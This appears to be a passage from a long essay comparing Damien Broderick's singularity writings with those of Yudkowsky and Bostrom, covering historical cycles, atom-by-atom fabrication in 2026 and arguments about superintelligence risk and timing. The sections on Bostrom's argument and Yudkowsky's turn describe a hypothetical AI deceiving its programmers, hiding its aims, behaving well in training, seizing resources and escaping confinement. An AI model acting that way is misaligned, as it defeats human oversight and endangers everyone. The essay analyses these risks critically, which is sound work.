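He borrowed these types from Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who had meant them for something else. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, matched rules to resources. Guardian rules, which permit force and deception, suit defending against loss. Commercial rules suit trade, and a third set suits things that anyone can copy without limit. An account on Nanotechnology Now traces the first two sets to the writer Jane Jacobs and argues that institutions need to divide labour between them. One country could therefore have police guarding against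 weapons, firms selling feedstock, and libraries giving away harmless designs. Treder, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, wanted work on a special administrative system to begin before the technology arrived. Broderick treated the three sets of rules as characters of whole societies, and so overlooked the option of combining them in one society.

He also fitted the types into a theory of history in which six phases of about fifty years each make up a 300-year cycle. The three phases between 1850 and 2000 roughly match the Guardian, commercial and information-sharing types. He suspected that the West was entering a new cycle and risked banality, superstition and serious conflict.

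The support for this is weak. He claimed to have traced the cycle through at least three repetitions, very few for a pattern with six loosely described parts. The other theorists he cited found cycles of different lengths, including one of four generations and a climate cycle that varied between 70 and 120 years. With so many cycles, almost any event will fall at a suitable point in one of them. The climate table he reproduced assigns nationalism, expansionary wars, good crops and prosperity to the years 2000 to 2024, a description that would fit many quarter-centuries. The cycles also do not help much with nanofactories, because security-minded rulers would want to control nanofactories in any century, and the three types belong to phases that ended in 2000 by his own dates.

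Broderick hedged most of this. He denied proposing numerology, and offered his ideas "diffidently", as a specialist in discourse theory and science fiction. He accepted that global warming might already have upset any climate cycle. He also accepted that a Singularity would presumably end the 300-year pattern for good, because longer lives would disrupt the replacement of one generation by the next. He wanted economists, sociologists and anthropologists to take up the question.

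His tone had darkened since 2000, when he judged the risks worth taking. He begins the 2006 essay by asking whether human nature or a greedy economy dooms people to such tyrannies, and he doesn't say whether the risks are still worth taking. But he had not changed his mind entirely. He told readers of *The Futurist* that he had discussed the gang wars in *The Spike* nearly a decade earlier, and that the unforeseeable changes of the Singularity would probably "overwhelm and surpass" such problems. That would not prevent the collapse if nanofactories arrived some years before the Singularity.

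In his novel *Transcension* (2002), Broderick imagined people who refuse advanced technology. Blackford, in *Post-human Futures*, describes an Earth under a benevolent AI, the Aleph, which has set aside enclaves for societies that have given up such technology to varying degrees. They can refuse it safely because the Aleph, which is far more powerful than they are, allows them to. Yudkowsky (2002), in *BOOK*, enjoyed the novel but had "issues with Aleph". The arrangement does not last, and the publisher Hachette describes a climax in which the solar system comes apart and everyone lives happily ever after, in some sense. Blackford called the book a thought experiment, and it is a poor forecast.

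### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Researchers can now build very small structures a few atoms at a time. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with carbon. The team works at a company in Ottawa, and the paper's co-authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another early nanotechnology theorist. At four degrees above absolute zero, they stand a three-legged molecule on a silicon surface, with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They then bring a silicon chip towards it until the pair bonds to a prepared spot on the chip, and pull the chip away with the carbon attached. Their largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, and they have also added one pair to another to make four-atom chains.

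Each step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. Unless the builders could correct mistakes, ten steps in a row at 93 per cent would all succeed slightly less than half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. Removing atoms is more reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that one tool designed for this removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and that they removed about ten atoms in sequence.

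AI has also begun to do such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that moves single molecules. Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that it spent more than 25 hours assembling one structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) called the Ottawa carbon work a step towards the matter compilers of science fiction, but said it had not yet reached them. Building a teacup this way would mean placing several trillion trillion atoms, and neither laboratory's equipment can build a copy of itself.

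## Broderick beside Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 1997 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom debated the singularity with Broderick in the 1990s and later became the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Broderick had used Yudkowsky's seed AI to explain takeoff. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the 1990s Bostrom did not sound much more worried than Broderick, and Yudkowsky sounded considerably less worried than either of them.

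### The review and the 1998 debate

Yudkowsky's 1997 review of *The Spike* raised four disputes with Broderick, none of them about danger. Yudkowsky complained that Broderick had quoted his dramatic conclusions without the reasoning behind them, which made Yudkowsky sound a little socialist. He noted that his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains had horrified Broderick, whom he thought too judgemental and too ready to act shocked. His most important objection was to describing life after the Singularity in human terms, which he called a huge waste of time. He thought people should work out how to reach the Singularity and leave the rest to their "future selves", who he assumed would exist.

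In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments, including Broderick's and Bostrom's.

Broderick called for hard thinking and public debate. He wrote that if people put off the analysis because the subject seemed frightening or silly, they would lose the chance to keep their "hands on the reins". He also passed on a warning from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, that talk of an incomprehensible future tends to end all discussion and make people feel helpless. But he spent much of his comment defending very long lives against those who think death gives life its sweetness. He predicted that many people would fill the extra centuries by following the progress of science. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of forecast,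 and Broderick did not predict what the machines would be doing.

Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for three different claims: that technology will develop extremely fast, that someone will create superhuman AI, and that nobody can predict anything beyond a certain date. He doubted the third. If it were true, he argued, nobody could foresee the effect of any action, so nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome. He thought the values of the first superintelligence would largely settle what happened next, and that its makers could influence those values. Greater intelligence would not make it abandon them for a worthier purpose. It might want only to turn the universe into park benches, though Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. He accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but only if its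 makers made a serious mistake, which by 2014 he thought would be very easy to do.

Yudkowsky also commented, though the 2013 book leaves him out. He said that his first loyalty was to the Singularity and that he would side with it against humanity if he had to choose. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, much cleverer minds will find and act on them. He admitted that he could be disastrously wrong if morality doesn't work that way. Vinge sympathized strongly with this comment but distrusted his sympathy, because many successful ideologies have claimed to be both good and inevitable. Broderick later combined the same two claims in his answer to Bill Joy.

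### Copies, buggies and "wow"

In his 2000 paper *Tearing Toward the Spike*, Broderick described Yudkowsky as dismissing warnings about the transition to superintelligence. This was a fair description of what Yudkowsky had written in 1998, but it was already going out of date.

On 27 September 2000, in a mailing-list thread about why an AI would want to be friendly, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not branch into many different kinds unless it had a drive to reproduce at its own expense. Broderick answered that Yudkowsky must be assuming that superintelligences would either never copy themselves or check their copies perfectly forever. He was thinking of evolution, because if copies differ slightly and resources are limited, the copies best at spreading will become the most common, whatever the original wanted.

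Yudkowsky told Broderick the next day that he found both assumptions more plausible than the alternatives. He argued that copies that made decisions by the same method would never seriously disagree, and could settle tiny differences by compromise or by tossing a coin. Together they would be like a single organism that could not get cancer. A superintelligence could foresee and prevent any drift that humans could foresee. Broderick replied with a joke, recommended Wil McCarthy's novel *Bloom*, and did not pursue the matter.

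Yudkowsky had the better argument about copies of one mind. His argument doesn't cover superintelligences that rival companies or governments build separately, because those could have different goals from the start. Agreement among a superintelligence's copies also doesn't make it safer for people, since it would be harder to stop if its goals were bad.

A month later they discussed whether it was too early to work on Friendly AI, meaning AI designed so that its goals remain good for humans. Broderick expected mainstream researchers to think so, and to see it as like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windshield that could survive the sound barrier. He added that this was "not *my* view". Yudkowsky replied that the comparison would fail as soon as someone built a buggy that could improve itself.

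On 6 November Yudkowsky admitted to another list member that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed morality was objective. He now tried to think about it strictly in terms of cause and effect.

The last of these exchanges, in June 2001, began with Tom Easton's review of *The Spike* in *Analog*. Broderick protested that Easton had invented a quotation, and that "wow" appears in the book only where he quotes Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that people should keep "wow" for things that are "really cool but fundamentally harmless", and that the right response to the Singularity was awe.

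### Yudkowsky's turn to danger

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length paper from 2001, Yudkowsky tried to design a benevolent AI and analysed how its psychology would differ from a human's. Friendliness would be the AI's highest goal, and everything else it pursued would be only a means to that. The design did not depend on confining the AI. Since programmers would describe friendliness imperfectly, the AI would treat their description as evidence of what they meant. It would then welcome corrections, because they would help it achieve the goal it already had.

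Yudkowsky later judged his younger self harshly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), one of several autobiographical essays, he described realizing that his early plans could have destroyed the world, and that his good intentions would not have prevented it. He concluded that he had to know a design would work, rather than merely know of no reason why it would fail.

Yudkowsky has since given up on Friendly AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he regards it as a failure because today's language models are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can inspect. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because companies grow an AI through training rather than write its goals into it, companies can't choose exactly what it will want. The book compares this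 with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but those people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI might behave well in training and want something quite different once it had more options.

They propose an international ban on building superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips and governments ready to use force to uphold the ban. This is close to Joy's relinquishment, but Yudkowsky would give up only one technology, and data centres are much easier to find than germ laboratories. The two authors also suggest making people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal about children's brains, which had horrified Broderick, was similar.

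### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom did much to establish the idea of existential risk, which he defined in a 2002 paper as a danger that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he applied the idea to AI.

First, nearly any level of intelligence could serve nearly any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A superintelligence could therefore understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

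Second, most goals make the same few things useful. Whether a machine's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Econlib (2016) published a list by Yudkowsky that adds deception. A paperclip maximiser would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and would hide its real aims until it was almost certain to succeed. It would not need to hate people to harm them, since they are made of atoms it could use. Broderick had also mentioned in 2000 that the Powers might recycle atoms, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained why Powers with many different goals might do so.

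Third, the first superintelligent machine might gain so large a lead that nobody could stop it. Bostrom's argument for this depended on a fast takeoff. If progress were slower, several machines and their owners might keep one another in check, though people could still lose out.

People therefore have to solve the problem of control beforehand. Testing a weak machine would not prove it safe, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong. A simple instruction would not be enough either, since a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Bostrom considered ways of limiting what a machine could do, such as cutting it off from the outside world, but he expected them to work only temporarily, so its makers would eventually have to give it the right goals.

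The second step is the most open to dispute, because it assumes a machine that pursues a goal without limit. An AI whose goal is to complete one small task and then stop has little reason to acquire vast resources. Bostrom anticipated this objection, arguing that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be quite certain it had counted them correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. His answer applies to a machine that keeps working to remove even a tiny chance of error. Whether training produces such machines is a question for experiment.

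### "Terrible Angels" and *Intelligence Unbound*

Broderick returned to the subject in "Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction", a 2012 essay for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The essay contains his passage on opacity, which includes a remark about Chernobyl and Fukushima. According to a post titled *Damien Broderick paper*, most of the rest summarises scenarios of the singularity and posthuman life. Broderick also recalled asking G. Harry Stine in 1996 about Stine's wildly wrong forecasts. Stine ignored them and replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

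Bostrom's 1998 objection applies directly to the passage on opacity. Broderick had repeated Sandberg's warning that talk of an unknowable future stops people from thinking, but he still seemed to find the idea more interesting than any method for predicting part of that future.

Broderick was more concrete two years later. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) collected 21 chapters on machine minds and uploading, and Broderick wrote the first of its two introductions, "Machines of Loving Grace (Let's Hope)". In it he predicted that people would probably develop machines of human ability and beyond in the next 25 to 100 years, or between 2039 and 2114. In 2000 he had expected upheaval by 2050 at the latest.

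He based part of this estimate on a Japanese supercomputer, which had needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in one per cent of a human brain. Simulating a whole brain in real time would take a computer about 240,000 times more powerful. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, reaching that level would take about 27 years, which Broderick rounded to 30. He allowed that researchers might find a method that needed less computing power, and they did. By 2026, AI systems that do not simulate a brain were doing expert work in programming and mathematics.

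In the introduction, Broderick asked whether designers could "defang hazardous AIs that might turn on us" and make them obedient, or whether that would be "slavery, mind bondage". He also asked whether it was technically possible to enforce friendship on minds beyond human understanding. He left these questions to the book's contributors, two of whom, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, proposed nine ways to bias an AI towards friendliness.

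*Creating Friendly AI* contains a possible answer to the question about slavery. Defanging an AI means suppressing something it wants to do. If its makers gave it benevolent goals from the beginning, they would have no contrary wish to suppress, and it would be no more a slave than parents are to a love of their children that they never chose. The answer is weaker for an AI that already has its own goals, because changing them might wrong it if it is conscious. Broderick was right to raise the problem, because a method of control could keep people safe and still be cruel to the machine.

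Near the end he predicted that AIs and uploads would face the same "Darwinian neighborhood pressures" as humans. He wrote that competition is fiercest between close relatives. Humans don't fight birds or bees for living space, but their ancestors wiped out the other human species, and chimpanzees survive only because people let them. He had dropped his worry about competing copies in 2000, but now he revived it and extended it to a world shared by ordinary people, enhanced people, uploads and AIs.

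By his own comparison, though, uploads should worry people more than AIs do, because uploads are closer relatives of humans and would want many of the same things. An AI with no use for farmland might leave people alone, much as people leave birds alone. Bostrom's argument suggests that this is too hopeful, because almost any ambitious goal needs energy and materials. A machine could therefore compete with humans without resembling them. People have also destroyed many birds just by clearing forests.

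### Probabilities and the cost of delay

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Bostrom has been less definite. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent. In 2014 he argued that disaster was a plausible default outcome of superintelligence, but he gave no figure, and Broderick never gave one either.

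All three would gain personally from a cure for ageing, so none of them could ignore the losses from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delay prevents an enormous number of possible future lives, because every year humanity leaves the energy of the stars unused. But extinction would prevent all of those lives, and he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

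In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, and he reaches a very different conclusion. These people can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If a successful superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Even with a 97 per cent chance that the machine killed everybody, the average expectation would be 3 per cent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, slightly more than they have now. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

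By this calculation, a short delay is worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety research is reducing the risk quickly. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to move quickly until superintelligence was within reach and then pause briefly before using it fully: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have the least time left. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

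This is the best support anyone has given for Broderick's verdict that the risks were worth taking, and he too cared mainly about longer lives for people now alive. But the argument leaves out everyone who might be born later. It also assumes that a small chance of living for many centuries makes up for a large chance of dying soon, a trade many people would refuse, especially on behalf of their children. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a long delay because they expect almost nobody to survive the alternative. If the chance of success is below 3 per cent, Bostrom's own calculation also supports waiting until the odds improve.

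### Unknown motives

The best case for Broderick's refusal to predict what the Powers would want is how much the views of his two contemporaries changed. In 1998 Yudkowsky was fairly sure that superintelligences would discover the true morality and follow it. Within a few years he had rejected that view, and by 2025 he was nearly certain that they would kill everyone. Bostrom at first found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine with absurd goals, but later wrote a book about how people might do so by accident. Both had reasons for changing their minds, but an observer could fairly doubt the next confident prediction. The opacity of today's AI models also gives Broderick some support.

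The reply is that unknown motives are themselves a reason for caution. Few people would give control of a city's water supply to a stranger whose motives were unknown. People can also predict a lot without knowing motives in detail, a point Yudkowsky has often made with chess. An amateur who plays Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves but can predict who will win. If a superintelligence needs resources that people are using, those people can expect to lose them even if they don't know why it needs them.

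The chess comparison assumes that the two sides want incompatible things, but Broderick thought nobody could know whether they would. Yudkowsky and Bostrom answer that only a small share of possible goals leave room for human beings. But a machine's makers will try to give it goals from that small share rather than choose at random, so the danger depends on how well they can do this. Not knowing how well they can do it does not justify near-certainty of extinction, but it doesn't justify going ahead either. Broderick could consistently have said that he did not know what the Powers would want, and that people should find out how to influence their motives before building one.
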